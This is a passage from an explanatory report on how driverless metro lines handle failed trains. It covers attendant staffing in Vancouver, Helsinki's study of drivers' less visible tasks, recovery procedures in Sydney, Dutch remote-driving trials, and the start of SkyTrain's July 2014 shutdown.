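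The center built a prototype workstation to address this and revised it through several rounds of user tests. Each operator is responsible for all the trains in one area. A large wall projection shows the current situation there to the operator and to the dispatchers and traffic controllers in the same room. If a train stops because of a faulty door or animals on the track, the operator receives a request to take over. The operator uses live video from the front of the train to assess the situation, drives the train clear with a lever, then returns it to automatic running.

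A separate project is developing a job profile for these operators. Ideas include giving them some of the dispatcher's work and having them drive trains even when nothing is wrong. The overview doesn't report how many people took part in the user tests or how quickly or accurately operators took over, so it is better evidence about the design problem than about whether the workstation solves it.

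Unlike the proposed operators, metro controllers mostly intervene in ways that don't involve driving. The findings on monitoring probably still apply to them, since they also watch a system that usually needs no intervention. The German researchers' remedy would vary the work within a shift, whereas RATP varied it from week to week. RATP's rotation kept controllers familiar with the trains and tunnels but did little for someone halfway through a quiet evening at the screens.

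### Work that needs someone at the train

Cameras inside the cars and on the platforms don't show what is underneath a train. If a passenger reports a bang from below the floor, a controller can check fault messages and question the passenger, but may have to send someone to inspect the wheels and track before recording that the train can safely continue.

Bougeard said that most incidents on Line 1 come from passengers who get stuck in closing doors or try to reopen them. A controller in the control center can talk to these passengers but can't pull a strap out of the door or repair its mechanism. When a door fails, a controller working out on the line goes to the train and either drives it manually or gets the passengers off so that it can continue automatically. Bougeard put the disruption at about ten minutes.

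Crowds are also difficult to manage from a distance. Control-center staff can explain a delay and ask passengers to stay aboard, and clear announcements may keep some from forcing the doors. But the staff can't physically help a frightened passenger or clear a way to someone who has fainted.

If remote action fails on a train with no staff aboard, technical staff have to travel to it. Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich warn that this could cause considerable delay unless those staff are already close by. In 2018, Line 1 had seven controllers out on the line for such cases, more than twice as many as at the control desks.

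## What roving attendants and station staff do

An operator that takes drivers off its trains has to find out what they did besides driving and decide who, if anyone, will take over those tasks. The British principles call for this assessment. Researchers in Finland made a detailed one for the Helsinki metro, which was due to become driverless by the end of 2014.

### What drivers did besides driving

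For *Hidden roles of the train driver* (2011), Karvonen, Aaltonen, Wahlström and colleagues carried out three linked studies. They first interviewed three drivers, four traffic controllers and five people who did both jobs. They then rode in the cab with four drivers, staying silent for the first full run to avoid disturbing the work and asking questions after that. Finally, at a workshop, they showed participants photographs and video of their own work and asked them to explain it.

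All three studies used Core-Task Analysis, which starts from the result a job has to produce, in this case safe trains that run on schedule. The researchers then look for what makes that result hard to achieve, such as events that need a fast reaction, parts of the system that affect one another, and situations nobody can predict. They also identify the skills, knowledge and cooperation that workers use to cope. Because the method describes what running the railway requires rather than how to use the cab controls, its findings still apply to trains without a cab.

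The drivers had four main tasks: operating the train, taking care of passengers, watching events outside, and dealing with anything unusual. The full study, reprinted in Karvonen's (2019) dissertation *User Experience Goals in Human-Centred Design of Safety-Critical Systems*, gives many examples of the less visible work. Drivers arriving at a station could tell at a glance if something was out of the ordinary, and they paid special attention to children, drunk people and passengers with poor sight. One driver had made an emergency stop when a truck fell off a bridge onto the track. Drivers also fixed minor faults themselves. The newer trains gave many false alarms, which the drivers recognized because they came at the same places on the line, something a controller who saw only the alarm might not know.

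Drivers also connected people who worked in different places. They described conditions on the line to the controllers, called guards to deal with troublesome passengers, and repaired faults with advice from maintenance staff. When they changed shifts, they told the next driver about faults and delays. The researchers mapped these contacts and concluded that only the driver's basic control of the train could pass to a computer without further thought.

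The study is better evidence of what drivers did than of how much harm would follow if nobody did it. The operator chose the participants, and *Unraveling Metro Train Driver's Work* (2010), an earlier conference paper on the research, notes that the small number of drivers observed may have affected the results. The drivers were also judging a plan that would make their profession obsolete, although nobody was due to lose a job. Some of their concerns applied mainly to Helsinki. For example, its tunnels had no walkway beside the track, and its automation plan left out obstacle detectors because the harsh weather would have made them unreliable.

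More recent research on British main-line drivers supports the general finding. In *'The eyes and ears of the railway'*, Chung and Fisher (2025) drew on 46 interviews and observation of driver training. They found that formal rules did not cover everything that happened on the tracks, and that drivers used their own knowledge to judge hazards and to challenge instructions they thought unsafe. This evidence also comes largely from drivers' own accounts, but the study was about safety culture, not a plan to replace them.

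Helsinki never tested the predictions. Its operator gave up the driverless plan after technical problems and a dispute over cost, and trains using the signaling it has now ordered will carry staff except when reversing at the ends of the lines, according to Railway Gazette (2026).

### Where the driver's tasks went

The table shows what happens to these tasks on an unattended line. It combines the British principles with practice in Vancouver, so other operators may divide the work differently.

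| Driver's task | Who or what does it now | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating, braking, stopping at the platform | System | Staff drive only when the system can't |
| Closing the doors and checking that they are clear | System | An attendant or station worker deals with a door that stays blocked |
| Watching the track in stations | System, through platform doors or detectors | An attendant may have to inspect the track after an alarm |
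| Watching the track between stations | System if the train has an obstacle detector, otherwise nobody | The line depends on fences, tunnels and viaducts to keep the track clear |
| Making announcements and answering passengers | Control center | One employee may serve the whole line |
| Noticing passengers who need help or may cause danger | Station staff, or the control center by camera | At an unstaffed station, nobody does this unless someone is watching the camera |
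| Fixing small faults and driving a failed train | Roving attendant | The attendant has to reach the train first |
| Leading passengers out of a stopped train | Roving attendant | Until the attendant arrives, controllers can only talk to the passengers |
| Describing an incident to the controllers | Roving attendant or station staff | Until they arrive, controllers rely on cameras, alarms and passengers |
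| Noticing unusual sounds from the train or track | Station staff, in part | Between stations, nobody does this |

Staff now have to travel to much of the work that people still do. A Helsinki driver could walk back to a faulty door within moments, while an attendant may be several stations away. The tasks that nobody has taken over mostly involved noticing things in passing, as drivers did. Kanazawa is an example of what can happen when nobody does this.

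The Helsinki researchers expected the metro to need more staff in its stations and trains once the drivers had gone. Vancouver has taken a similar approach, and its attendants have many duties besides rescuing trains.

### The attendant's job in Vancouver

BCRTC's *Skytrain Attendant*, a job posting from March 2026, describes the work on the Expo and Millennium lines, which BCRTC runs. Attendants help passengers, inspect fares, correct simple mechanical and electrical faults, and respond to emergencies. A key part of the job is driving trains manually during some emergencies and disruptions, and recruits must pass training and tests in this. The posting requires a high-school education and an ordinary driver's license but doesn't require railway experience. The pay is C$42.24 an hour, with a lower rate in the first year.

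Vancouver's SkyTrain attendants train intensively for six weeks and then for two weeks on the job, according to Mo Hassabou, BCRTC's manager of field operations, in *What’s the role of SkyTrain Attendants?* (2023), a podcast by the regional transport authority, TransLink. Helsinki's metro and tram drivers train for six months, according to *Become a driver*, a recruitment page from the city's transport operator, Kaupunkiliikenne. Vancouver's attendants therefore learn a broader job in about a third of the time. They also drive much less often, so they have fewer chances to keep up the skill, and they may need it most when something has already gone wrong.

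In the podcast, attendant Jen Byrne described a typical shift. It starts with a briefing on any alarms or escalators that are out of order. Attendants then open their stations, check the equipment, and look for objects on the track that might tempt someone to climb down. During rush hour they stand on the platform and watch passengers and trains. A yellow light on the outside of a train shows a fault, and a red one can mean a problem with a door.

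Byrne also listens to the trains. If one sounds wrong as it leaves, Byrne listens to the next few before deciding whether the fault is in the train or the track. Controllers sometimes ask attendants what they can hear. Experienced staff in Vancouver therefore still do some of the drivers' less visible work, but only at stations where they are on the platform.

Attendants can also overrule the control center, according to Hassabou. If a controller wants to send a train on and the attendant thinks it shouldn't move, the attendant is expected to insist on taking it out of service. The job posting includes security among attendants' duties, but Hassabou said that they leave enforcement to transit police and security staff.

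Vancouver's Canada Line, which has a separate operator, AtkinsRéalis, also trains its attendants to drive. AtkinsRéalis requires them to be certified in the line's operating rules and classes the job as safety-critical. Nuremberg retrained its drivers to advise passengers in stations and to step in when the automated metro has problems, according to *Automation Myth #1*.

In 2014, Vancouver's SkyTrain had about 40 to 45 attendants and field supervisors on duty during the day for 33 stations, 49 km of line and up to 58 trains. That was slightly more than one person per station, but less than one per train when all 58 were running. The figures come from McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review that TransLink commissioned after two long shutdowns that July.

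### Why some operators staff every train

Some operators put an employee on every train, so an attendant doesn't have to travel to reach it. Under the formal grades, staff are on board only if the train can't run without them. This is true of London's Docklands Light Railway, where attendants close the doors. But the Railway and Transport Strategy Centre (RTSC) at Imperial College London found that some metros capable of unattended running also have attendants on all their trains, for reasons such as customer service. It named this arrangement attended GoA4 and presented its research on unattended metros in Washington in 2015.

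Railway Gazette reported that Helsinki scaled back its automation plan in 2012 so that an employee on each train would close the doors and manage other functions. Because the trains would have needed this employee, the arrangement would not have been attended GoA4.

An attendant on board can calm passengers at once and, with the right training, get a failed train moving without waiting for a colleague. Passengers may also prefer to have staff aboard. Europe's Rail's *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (2026) describes a survey of 519 European passengers who strongly accepted GoA2 and GoA3, both of which keep staff on the train. The survey didn't measure safety, and having an attendant aboard doesn't guarantee that someone will stop the train in time, as the Taichung collision showed.

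McNeil Management Services estimated that staffing every train would add almost C$20 million a year to SkyTrain's operating budget of C$107 million, an increase of nearly a fifth.

UITP's totals can include attended lines, where an employee is already on board when a train fails. Short recovery times on those lines wouldn't show how quickly an operator can reach a train with no staff aboard.

### Vancouver's intrusion alarms

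The most common reason to send out an attendant may be minor. SkyTrain's stations had open platforms at the time of the 2014 review, so the operator used pressure plates on the Expo Line and optical sensors on the Millennium Line to detect people and objects on the track. A bird or a sheet of newspaper could trigger an optical sensor. The pressure plates responded to a load of 10 pounds (4.5 kg), which could come from a soft drink can when a train passed over it.

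An intrusion alarm puts an approaching train into emergency braking, and trains behind it have to stop too. Service through the station can't resume until an employee has checked the track. McNeil Management Services found that this took from 3 to more than 15 minutes, depending mainly on how far away the nearest available attendant was. Intrusion alarms caused about half of all delays and half of the total delay time.

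The number of alarms had also risen after the operator made the sensors more sensitive for safety reasons in November 2013. Before the change, there were about 275 to 300 alarms and almost 125 emergency brakings a month. Afterward, there were about 450 alarms and almost 275 emergency brakings a month. Most of the alarms were false, in that the sensors had detected an object and not a person. The age of the pressure plates added to the problem.

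These figures don't quite fit another count in the review, which attributes more than 4,500 delay events to intrusions in the first eight months of 2014. Eight months at 450 alarms a month would give only 3,600. The review doesn't explain the difference, which might arise because one alarm can delay several trains.

Clearing the alarms would take less than 1% of the attendants' working time, even at 15 minutes each. At that rate, 450 alarms a month would need about 113 hours, while 40 people on duty for 22 hours a day would provide about 26,400 hours a month, and 20 people would provide 13,200. Vancouver needs so many attendants partly because one has to be close by when an alarm goes off.

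### How many attendants a response target requires

The review proposed that staff should be able to reach a station and clear an alarm within about 10 minutes, and reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes. The 20-minute target was meant to get an attendant to the train before passengers began leaving on their own, which had happened after about 30 minutes in July 2014. The review accepted that long gaps between stations would sometimes make this target impossible to meet.

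Suppose a 30 km line has 21 stations, 1.5 km apart, and trains average 40 km/h including stops. A controller takes one minute to contact an attendant, who then waits up to two minutes for a train and needs two minutes to inspect the track. The 10-minute target leaves five minutes for the ride, enough to travel two stations in either direction. Each attendant can therefore cover five stations, and the line needs at least five attendants.

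The operator needs many more attendants if trains can't take them to the alarm. They have seven minutes left to walk, enough to cover only 630 m, so every station needs its own attendant. For a train stopped between stations, the example allows three minutes to contact the attendant and make the track safe. Walking 1.5 km takes almost 17 more minutes, which just meets the 20-minute target. Each attendant can cover 3 km of line, so the operator needs ten.

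| Target | How the attendant travels | Distance covered each way | Minimum on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear a station alarm in 10 minutes | By train | 3 km | 5 |
| Clear a station alarm in 10 minutes | On foot | 0.6 km | 21 |
| Reach a stopped train in 20 minutes | On foot | 1.5 km | 10 |

The largest number comes from a situation in which the railway has stopped carrying staff. An alarm can cause this by holding up the trains the attendant might have used. Attendants could sometimes go by road, but their arrival would then depend on traffic and access to the station.

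All three numbers are minimums because they assume every attendant is available, and some will be on a break or looking after a sick passenger. If each attendant is busy a fifth of the time, an area with one attendant will have nobody free for a fifth of its alarms. With two attendants per area, both would be busy for only 4% of alarms if they became busy independently. Illness and crowding often keep several people busy in the same place, so the real benefit of a second attendant would be smaller. The operator would also need ten people instead of five to cover the line by train.

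On Vancouver's 49 km of line, one attendant for every 3 km would mean about 17 on duty. The system had more than twice that many staff, and the review still recommended more. One reason is that attendants looked after stations as well as trains. Another is that the calculation assumes only one train has failed, but a shutdown can leave dozens waiting for help at once.

The review budgeted about C$1 million a year for meeting the targets. At the 2026 hourly rate, staffing one post 22 hours every day costs about C$339,000 a year before benefits. The budget would pay for about three more posts at that rate, or somewhat more at 2014 wages. The proposal therefore depended largely on where the operator placed its existing staff.

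### The "cry wolf" effect

Frequent false alarms can also make people respond more slowly or less carefully to the next alarm. McNeil Management Services suggested that SkyTrain staff might be suffering from this "cry wolf" syndrome, but its review didn't measure whether response times had lengthened.

A rough calculation shows why the concern is plausible. If 40 people were on duty for 22 hours a day, in ten-hour shifts, each would clear an alarm about once every six shifts. If one alarm in a hundred involved a person, an attendant working four shifts a week would encounter one about every three years. The one-in-a-hundred figure is assumed, but at any similar rate an attendant judging from experience would expect the next alarm to be harmless. Inspection still matters because the alarm alone doesn't show whether a person is involved.

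More sensitive sensors may detect a person the old setting would have missed, but they also produce more false alarms, so staff come to expect a bottle or a bird. The review recommended newer laser or video systems that could better distinguish people from small objects, at an estimated cost of C$10 million. It also suggested platform-edge cameras, which would let a controller check the track without waiting for an attendant, although the controller would see the false alarms from every station on the line.

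When the intrusion alarms at a SkyTrain station fail, an attendant has to stand on the platform and watch the track, sometimes for several hours. The control center relies on the attendant to report anything that enters the track area. Hassabou told TransLink that attendants on this duty can't look at a phone or talk to passengers, which some passengers mistake for rudeness.

The attendant is slower than the sensor they replace, because they have to notice the danger and call the control center, where a controller has to understand the call and stop the train. The attendant also has to watch without a break, possibly outdoors in summer heat or winter cold.

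## How one failed train is recovered

A train that stops between stations and can't restart blocks every train behind it. To clear the line, the operator works through a series of steps that begins with the equipment on board and ends with passengers walking along the track. The later steps take longer and depend more on people and less on automatic protection.

The Office of Rail and Road expects the train operator and the infrastructure manager to agree in advance on a plan for recovering a failed train. Once a train counts as failed in service, the plan must let controllers either switch it to a "limp home" configuration, in which it continues with reduced functions, or make the train and the track leading to it safe for staff, who can then recover or evacuate the train.

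The table splits this outline into seven steps, each taken if the one before fails. The British principles leave speeds and times to the operator, so the figures in the last column are rough assumptions.

| Step | Who decides | What must be established first | Automatic protection | Speed and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to the duplicate computer | Equipment | The second computer works and has the train's position | All | Normal speed; seconds |
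| Automatic retry | Equipment | The missing confirmation has returned | All | Normal speed; under 1 minute |
| Remote reset | Controller | Doors closed, nobody on the track, no sign of damage | All, if the position survives the reset | Normal speed; 1–3 minutes |
| Slow automatic running | Controller | Brakes work, route ahead locked and clear | Train protection, with a lower speed limit | 15–25 km/h; 1–2 minutes to start |
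| Attendant drives | Controller, then attendant | Train held still until the attendant is aboard, route ahead clear | Full, a speed limit only, or none | Up to 25 km/h; 10–15 minutes, mostly travel |
| Another train pushes or pulls | Controller | Failed train secured, rescue train empty | Little or none | About 15 km/h; 15–30 minutes |
| Evacuation on foot | Controller, with staff at the train | Train can't move, power off, neighboring track blocked | None for people on the track | Walking pace; 20 minutes or more |

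Few failures need all seven steps. If the track has lost traction power, restarting a computer won't help. A jammed brake can keep the train from moving whether an attendant or the automatic system is driving. In a fire, evacuation may have to come first.

### Steps that need nobody at the train

Many driverless trains carry two sets of control equipment, often one at each end. One controls the train while the other tracks the train's position, ready to take over if the first fails. Passengers may not notice the change. But a second set doesn't help if both receive the same bad input, such as a false signal that a door is open.

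The equipment can also retry whatever failed, such as a door test or a radio connection. This is safe because the train still has to meet its normal conditions for moving. *Results of automatically stabling a train* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial of automatic running, without passengers, by the Dutch national railway, NS. A positioning error made the train brake fully, and it couldn't move again until it had a valid position.

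If the retries fail, a controller may be able to restart a computer or reset a circuit breaker remotely. The controller should first check the fault messages and cameras, because a restart can make the problem worse. If it erases the train's record of its position, the signaling system can no longer locate the train, which may then need a driver.

A reset also must not be used to overrule a safety check. In 2025, a Sydney metro train ran with a door open while staff kept passengers away from it. The state's transport minister, John Graham, said the staff's manual override was not the correct procedure, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Sydney Metro* (2025).

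Limp-home running is usually the last chance to bring passengers to a platform without sending anyone to the train. The train might run on half its motors, or creep forward when its exact position is uncertain. If the position is uncertain, the signaling has to lock the route and keep the whole section ahead clear, because it can't calculate a reliable stopping point close behind another train. Limp-home running doesn't help if the brakes, the traction power or the protection system has failed.

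### An attendant takes the controls

Controllers in Sydney first use the supervision software to restrain a failed unattended train. They then cancel the affected routes and block other trains from the section. Next, they send qualified workers to drive the train to a station or help evacuate it, and they can also arrange a rescue by an empty, manually driven train. The operator's procedure, Metro Trains Sydney's *Protecting rail traffic* (2025), sets out this order. Without the restraint, the train could move off while a worker was boarding if the fault cleared.

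Once aboard, the attendant opens a driving console, which must have a view of the track ahead under the British principles. The driving mode determines how much protection remains. In protected manual mode, the protection system stays active and the console shows a target speed from the signaling. In restricted manual mode, the equipment typically enforces only a low speed limit, and the attendant has to obey signals beside the track. If the train isn't standing at a signal, the controller tells the attendant how far to go, according to Metro Trains Sydney's *Communications Based Train Control (CBTC) systems* (2025).

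The attendant can also bypass the protection altogether, which leaves only the operating rules and the attendant's judgment. On the Washington metro, whose trains have drivers, the rules required a train with its protection cut out to stay below 10 mph (16 km/h) and to have clear track ahead and behind, according to the region's rail safety commission, WMSC (2021).

When a Sydney train fails for no known reason while a driver is using protected manual mode, the driver can do a quick test. With the controller's permission, the driver tries to move the train 5 m forward in restricted manual mode and, if that fails, with the train control bypassed. If either attempt works, the driver asks for permission to continue to the nearest station. If the train moves only with the control bypassed, the fault is probably in the control equipment. If it doesn't move at all, the problem is probably with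 its brakes, motors or power, and it needs a rescue train. The procedure lists this test only for trains with a driver, but an attendant who had just boarded a stalled train would learn the same things from it.

A failure soon after Sydney's first driverless line opened shows the full recovery sequence in its most favorable form. A train heading toward Tallawong stopped communicating with the control system between Epping and Cherrybrook. A customer journey coordinator, one of the line's roving staff, drove it to Cherrybrook, and the passengers continued to Tallawong on the same train. The operator then sent the train to the depot and put a replacement into service. Andrew Constance, then the transport minister, said the failure was "rectified within 25 minutes", according to an archived news report, News Sniffer's *Sydney metro*. That figure is a politician's summary and doesn't separate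 the coordinator's travel time from the driving time.

The British principles are less clear about whether passengers may stay aboard. They list driving by an attendant, remote driving and a recovery train as ways to move a failed train "following evacuation of passengers". Read literally, this means passengers must get down onto the track even when an attendant could drive them to a platform in two minutes. But the rule on failed trains lets staff "recover or evacuate" them, which suggests evacuation isn't always necessary. Sydney's practice is more sensible if the brakes work and the line ahead is clear, because walking hundreds of people through a tunnel is also risky.

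### Another train, or a walk along the track

A rescue train has to enter a section that is already occupied, which the signaling normally prevents. The Sydney procedure therefore calls for an empty, manually driven train, and the controller must tell its driver where the failed train is. If the nearest train is full, it first has to unload at a platform.

For other rail vehicles, such as maintenance trains, Sydney lets a controller authorize entry to an occupied section only to help a disabled train. Metro Trains Sydney's *Disabled rail traffic* (2025) requires the controller to be assured first that the disabled train won't move. A driver coupling to a train that could roll away or start under its own power would be in serious danger. After coupling, the crew may have to release the failed train's brakes.

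The train behind is often the natural choice to rescue a failed train because it already faces the right way, but its driver has to push from the rear and can't see the track ahead. The British principles require the driver to have clear information about the track, from cameras on the failed train or from an assistant at its front. Metro Trains Sydney's *Propelling rail traffic* (2025) requires a worker at the front whenever a vehicle is pushed in ordinary manual working, and the driver must stop immediately after losing contact with that worker. The rule permits pushing only when pulling isn't practicable.

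Evacuation on foot gets the passengers out but leaves the train on the line. The Office of Rail and Road requires an evacuation plan, with timings, that operators can carry out anywhere on the system and that works at least as well as having staff aboard. Emergency doors should normally open on the less dangerous side of the train, and only after staff have made sure it cannot move by itself. In Sydney, controllers must also block any neighboring track that the failed train might obstruct. Because of these preparations, an evacuation can take longer to start than passengers expect.

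### Returning the train to automatic control

After an attendant has driven a failed train to a station, the signaling system may still be unable to locate it exactly. In Sydney, axle counters provide a less precise backup by counting wheels as they enter and leave fixed sections of track.

If a 150 m train stops reporting its position in a 400 m section, the axle counters show that the section is occupied, but the rear of the train could be anywhere in the first 250 m. The signaling therefore has to keep the following train out of the whole section.

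To return to automatic running, the train typically has to locate itself by passing over a beacon, a fixed reference point on the track. A second beacon confirms its direction and checks the distance it has measured since the first. The signaling compares this position with the sections that the axle counters show as occupied. It must also rule out a second vehicle in the same section, because the section shows as occupied whether it holds one vehicle or two. The attendant then stops the train, switches it to automatic and closes the console, and the train must pass its usual departure checks.

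The Dutch trial tried to avoid the first manual run. When the train started up, software chose a reference beacon and used it to give the automatic driving system a position until the train reached the next beacon. Braakman and colleagues report that, after some initial adjustments, this worked on every day of automatic running. A system that relied on a stored position would need to check whether anyone had moved the train while its computer was off.

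An error in the train's reported position becomes more dangerous at re-entry. Until then, the train moves slowly and has a whole section to itself. Afterward, the signaling uses the reported position to let other trains approach at speed. If that position were 200 m ahead of the true one, the signaling could let the train behind run 200 m too far.

Responsibility for the train changes hands at the same time. The attendant has been watching the track and following spoken instructions, while the automatic trains nearby follow limits sent by radio. A mistake about who or what controls each train can lead to a collision, as in Kuala Lumpur in 2021, when a manually driven train hit an automatic one. Controllers have time for careful checks with one train at a station, but after a signaling failure they may have to bring back dozens.

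### A stall at a two-minute headway

Suppose trains run every two minutes with 600 passengers each, and one stalls halfway between two stations, 45 seconds after leaving the first. The train behind is due to leave that station 75 seconds later. If the controller doesn't hold it at the platform by then, another 600 people may be stuck in the tunnel.

| Time since the stall | Trains held up behind | Passengers, including the stalled train |
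|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1,800 |
| 10 minutes | 5 | 3,600 |
| 20 minutes | 10 | 6,600 |

The table shows how many trains should already have passed the point where the train stalled. At this headway, the 25-minute delay in Sydney would have held up 12 trains.

Within the first minute, the equipment has switched computers and finished its retries. The controller should call an attendant after about two minutes, while still trying a remote reset. If the attendant needs ten minutes to reach the train and three to board, test it and get permission to move, the train moves after 15 minutes, with seven trains waiting. If the controller instead spends ten minutes diagnosing the fault before calling anyone, the train moves after 23 minutes, with 11 waiting.

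Calling an attendant early is worthwhile even if the trip usually proves unnecessary. Suppose the controller could call two or five minutes into a stall, and a remote reset clears four faults out of five. In the fifth case, the later call makes the 4,800 people on eight trains wait three minutes longer, a total of 240 passenger-hours. That averages 48 passenger-hours per stall, while a wasted trip takes perhaps 20 minutes of an attendant's time.

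Within five minutes, the controller should stop trying to restart the train remotely and should restrain it, so that the attendant can go onto the track as soon as the line is safe. The attendant can travel toward the train while the controller does this. The controller may have to weigh sending the attendant against leaving a station uncovered.

The decision to start a rescue is separate from the attendant's attempt to get the stalled train moving. Unloading the train behind might take four minutes, running it slowly up to the stalled train three, and coupling the trains and releasing the brakes eight. If the rescue begins only when the attendant finds, at 15 minutes, that the train won't move, its passengers start moving at 30 minutes. Passengers in Vancouver began leaving stopped trains after about that long in July 2014. Unloading the train behind at ten minutes would save five minutes,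 but would put 600 people on a platform unnecessarily if the attendant succeeded.

Delays also continue after the blockage is cleared. If trains keep arriving at 30 an hour and the line can handle up to 36, a queue of seven takes 70 minutes to clear. Controllers can shorten this by turning some trains back before they reach the queue.

### What remote driving needs

A remote driver could drive the train in place of the attendant, without having to travel to it. The British principles allow this if the driver is competent, has a clear view of the track ahead and stays below a set speed. From June to September 2025, NS tested remote driving on a regional line between Hengelo and Enschede. *Results of GoA1 remote controlled stabling* (Braakman, Lammers and colleagues, 2026) describes 92 runs, covering about 750 km, with drivers controlling the train from Utrecht, some 120 km away. A safety driver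 stayed on the train.

Each cab had four cameras, which showed the track at normal and enhanced zoom, the coupler, and the pantograph that collects power from the overhead wire. The picture usually reached the driver's screen 150 to 200 milliseconds after the camera captured it. If the train lost contact with the driving desk for two seconds, or the connection was too slow for that long, the train braked automatically to a stop. To start again, the driver had to return the control lever to zero, so that an old command couldn't make the train accelerate.

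At 80 km/h, a train travels about 4 m during a 200-millisecond delay and 44 m during the two seconds before automatic braking. At 20 km/h, it travels about 1 m and 11 m. These distances are one reason for a speed cap, and how far the driver can see is another. In the separate trial of automatic running, the stereo camera reliably detected a person at 50 m. Braakman and colleagues calculated that, with a one-second reaction time, the train could stop within that distance from 34 km/h. If a remote driver could see no farther and took 1.5 seconds longer to react, the limit would fall to about 29 km/h.

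The connection worked well on most runs, but congestion made remote driving impossible when a music festival with 17,500 visitors took place beside the line. Network delays peaked at 1,200 milliseconds, according to a presentation by Europe's Rail (2026), the EU rail research partnership that ran the project. A metro that uses a public network could face the same problem when a stalled train fills a station with people on their phones, unless the network reserves capacity for the train.

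The NS drivers quickly learned to accelerate and brake, but had trouble judging speed and distance. Some felt motion sick, and their workload rose. Braakman and colleagues report that the trains stopped an average of 0.3 m from the mark at one station. This average is misleading because overshoots count as negative and short stops as positive, so they can cancel out. Some stops were more than 20 m off, enough to leave a metro train's doors facing the wrong platform doors. The safety driver had to intervene for safety once, because of a problem recognizing a trackside signal.

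Better displays may help with some of these problems. Europe's Rail's *Results of remotely controlled shunting* (2026), which reports on a separate test, recommends showing speed to a tenth of a kilometer per hour in the center of the operator's view, to make up partly for not feeling the train move.

### Why metros have seldom relied on it

Some of the failures that stop a driverless train would also disable remote driving. The Sydney train stopped because it had lost communication. If a remote driver's video and commands had used the same radio, the driver couldn't have moved the train either. The Dutch test train had a separate link over a public 4G and 5G network, but a metro would need strong coverage throughout its tunnels. A remote driver also can't move a train that has no traction power or free a jammed brake.

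Metros already have staff nearby who can drive, and their stations are usually close together. Sydney's procedure sends workers to a failed train and doesn't mention remote driving. Railway Signalling Concepts' *Metro Rail Restricted Manual Mode Cut Out Mode* reproduces some Indian metro rules that give an employee aboard a driverless train no responsibility for running it "except for failure recovery". Remote driving would save much more time on a long main line, where help may be an hour away.

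Main-line railways are therefore doing most of the development work. *Documentation of use cases for Remote Driving* (Inzirillo, Le Maguet and colleagues, 2023) lists 47 situations that engineers should design for. In many of them, a remote driver takes over because the automation has failed and the train would otherwise block the track.

In the Dutch trial of automatic running, a remote driver took over an automatic train simply by braking it to a stop, switching it to remote driving and continuing. This also worked after the train had stopped itself because the conditions for automatic running were no longer met. But the trial did not cover most of the ways the automation might fail, so it did not show that a remote driver could rescue a train with a serious fault.

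### Introducing it in stages

Europe's Rail published *Migration scenarios for Remote Driving* in July 2026. In it, Funke, Haber and colleagues find remote driving viable if railways introduce it gradually, use standard equipment and gain something useful at each stage. One of their proposed sequences starts with trains standing in a depot, then adds movement within the depot and empty runs to the first platform. Main-line running comes next, first without passengers and then with them, because trains with passengers involve the greatest complexity and risk.

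The Dutch trials were not commercially viable because they needed a driver on the train as well as one at the desk. Europe's Rail's *Analyses of data collected benefits and KPIs* (2026) likewise found that extra staff or investment could cancel the benefits. Funke and colleagues therefore define the smallest useful product as driving between two places with nobody aboard. This requires an emergency brake that operates if the connection fails, and a voice link on which a responsible person always answers the dispatcher. The remote desk in the trials had no such voice link.

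If an unattended train can no longer run automatically, someone could drive it remotely as a backup. For empty passenger trains, Funke and colleagues suggest that the remote driver need only bring the train to the nearest station or depot, where local staff can take over. The remote driver would need to be able to switch to the cab at the other end in case the train had to go back. The railway would also need a system that monitors its automatic trains and alerts someone when one gets into trouble. Although staff would rarely use this backup, it needs the same main functions as everyday remote driving, plus the monitoring.

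The recommendation is firmer for freight trains, which would have no staff aboard. Remote driving should be ready at the same time as unattended running, so that a failed train doesn't block the line. One person could supervise several automatic trains, but a remote driver would control only one. The remote driver's desk should suit occasional use and quick takeovers.

The recommendations cover main lines, depots and trams, not metros. Metros have advantages, such as closed track, similar trains and a single signaling system. But a metro train that stalls in service usually has passengers aboard, which puts its recovery in the last and riskiest stage of the sequence. An operator would also have to pay for cameras, radio capacity and remote drivers while keeping its attendants, because it would still need them to free jammed doors and lead passengers out.

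## What happens when the whole line stops

Attendants can usually cope with failed trains because the failures come one at a time and in different places. A common-cause failure is one fault that disables many trains at once, such as a loss of power or a crash of the central computers. Technicians may repair the fault within minutes, but the line can stay closed for hours if someone has to visit every train.

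### Average load and clearing time

An operator can have plenty of staff for scattered faults and far too few for a full stop. Two simple formulas show why. The first gives the average load, which is the share of their time that staff spend on failed trains:

Average load = trains × faults per train-hour × handling time ÷ staff

The second gives the time needed to clear the line after a common-cause failure:

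Clearing time = stopped trains × time per train ÷ teams able to work in parallel

Suppose a line runs 60 trains, each train has one fault per 50 hours of running, and each fault takes one person 10 minutes to handle. The fleet averages 1.2 faults an hour, or 12 minutes of work, so one person could handle them all and be busy only a fifth of the time. If all 60 trains stop together and each takes the same 10 minutes, that person needs ten hours.

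| Staff on duty | Average load | Clearing time, all working in parallel | Clearing time, one train at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 5 | 4% | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| 20 | 1% | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

The operator in the example would need 20 people to clear 60 trains within 30 minutes, which is about as long as Vancouver's passengers waited before walking out. Each of the 20 would spend 1% of a normal shift on failed trains. Few operators would pay for that unless the staff had other work, which is one reason to have attendants who also look after stations.

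The fault rate appears only in the first formula, so if better maintenance halves the number of faults, the average load halves but a line-wide stoppage takes just as long to clear. If the operator then cut staff to match the lighter load, the next line-wide stoppage would last longer.

Both formulas leave out the time staff need to reach the trains. The second also depends on how many teams can work at once, which may be far fewer than the number on duty. In Vancouver in 2014, an operating rule limited the number working at once to one.

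### Vancouver, July 17, 2014

The review by McNeil Management Services describes two shutdowns of SkyTrain's Expo and Millennium lines within five days. Four central computers each controlled part of the network and exchanged messages with computers on the trains. If a central computer lost contact with a train, the train stopped safely. An employee then had to drive it to a set point on the track and enter it into the system again, which took up to 10 minutes.

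At 4:38 pm on July 17, controllers saw messages that trains were stopping because they had lost communication. By 4:50 they had realized that every train in one computer's area was standing still. Technicians found no obvious cause until they noticed a light on a circuit board blinking more slowly than usual. The board was more than 20 years old, and the newer spares had different connectors. The technicians replaced it with a board from a training simulator, and the computer was working normally by 7:50 pm.

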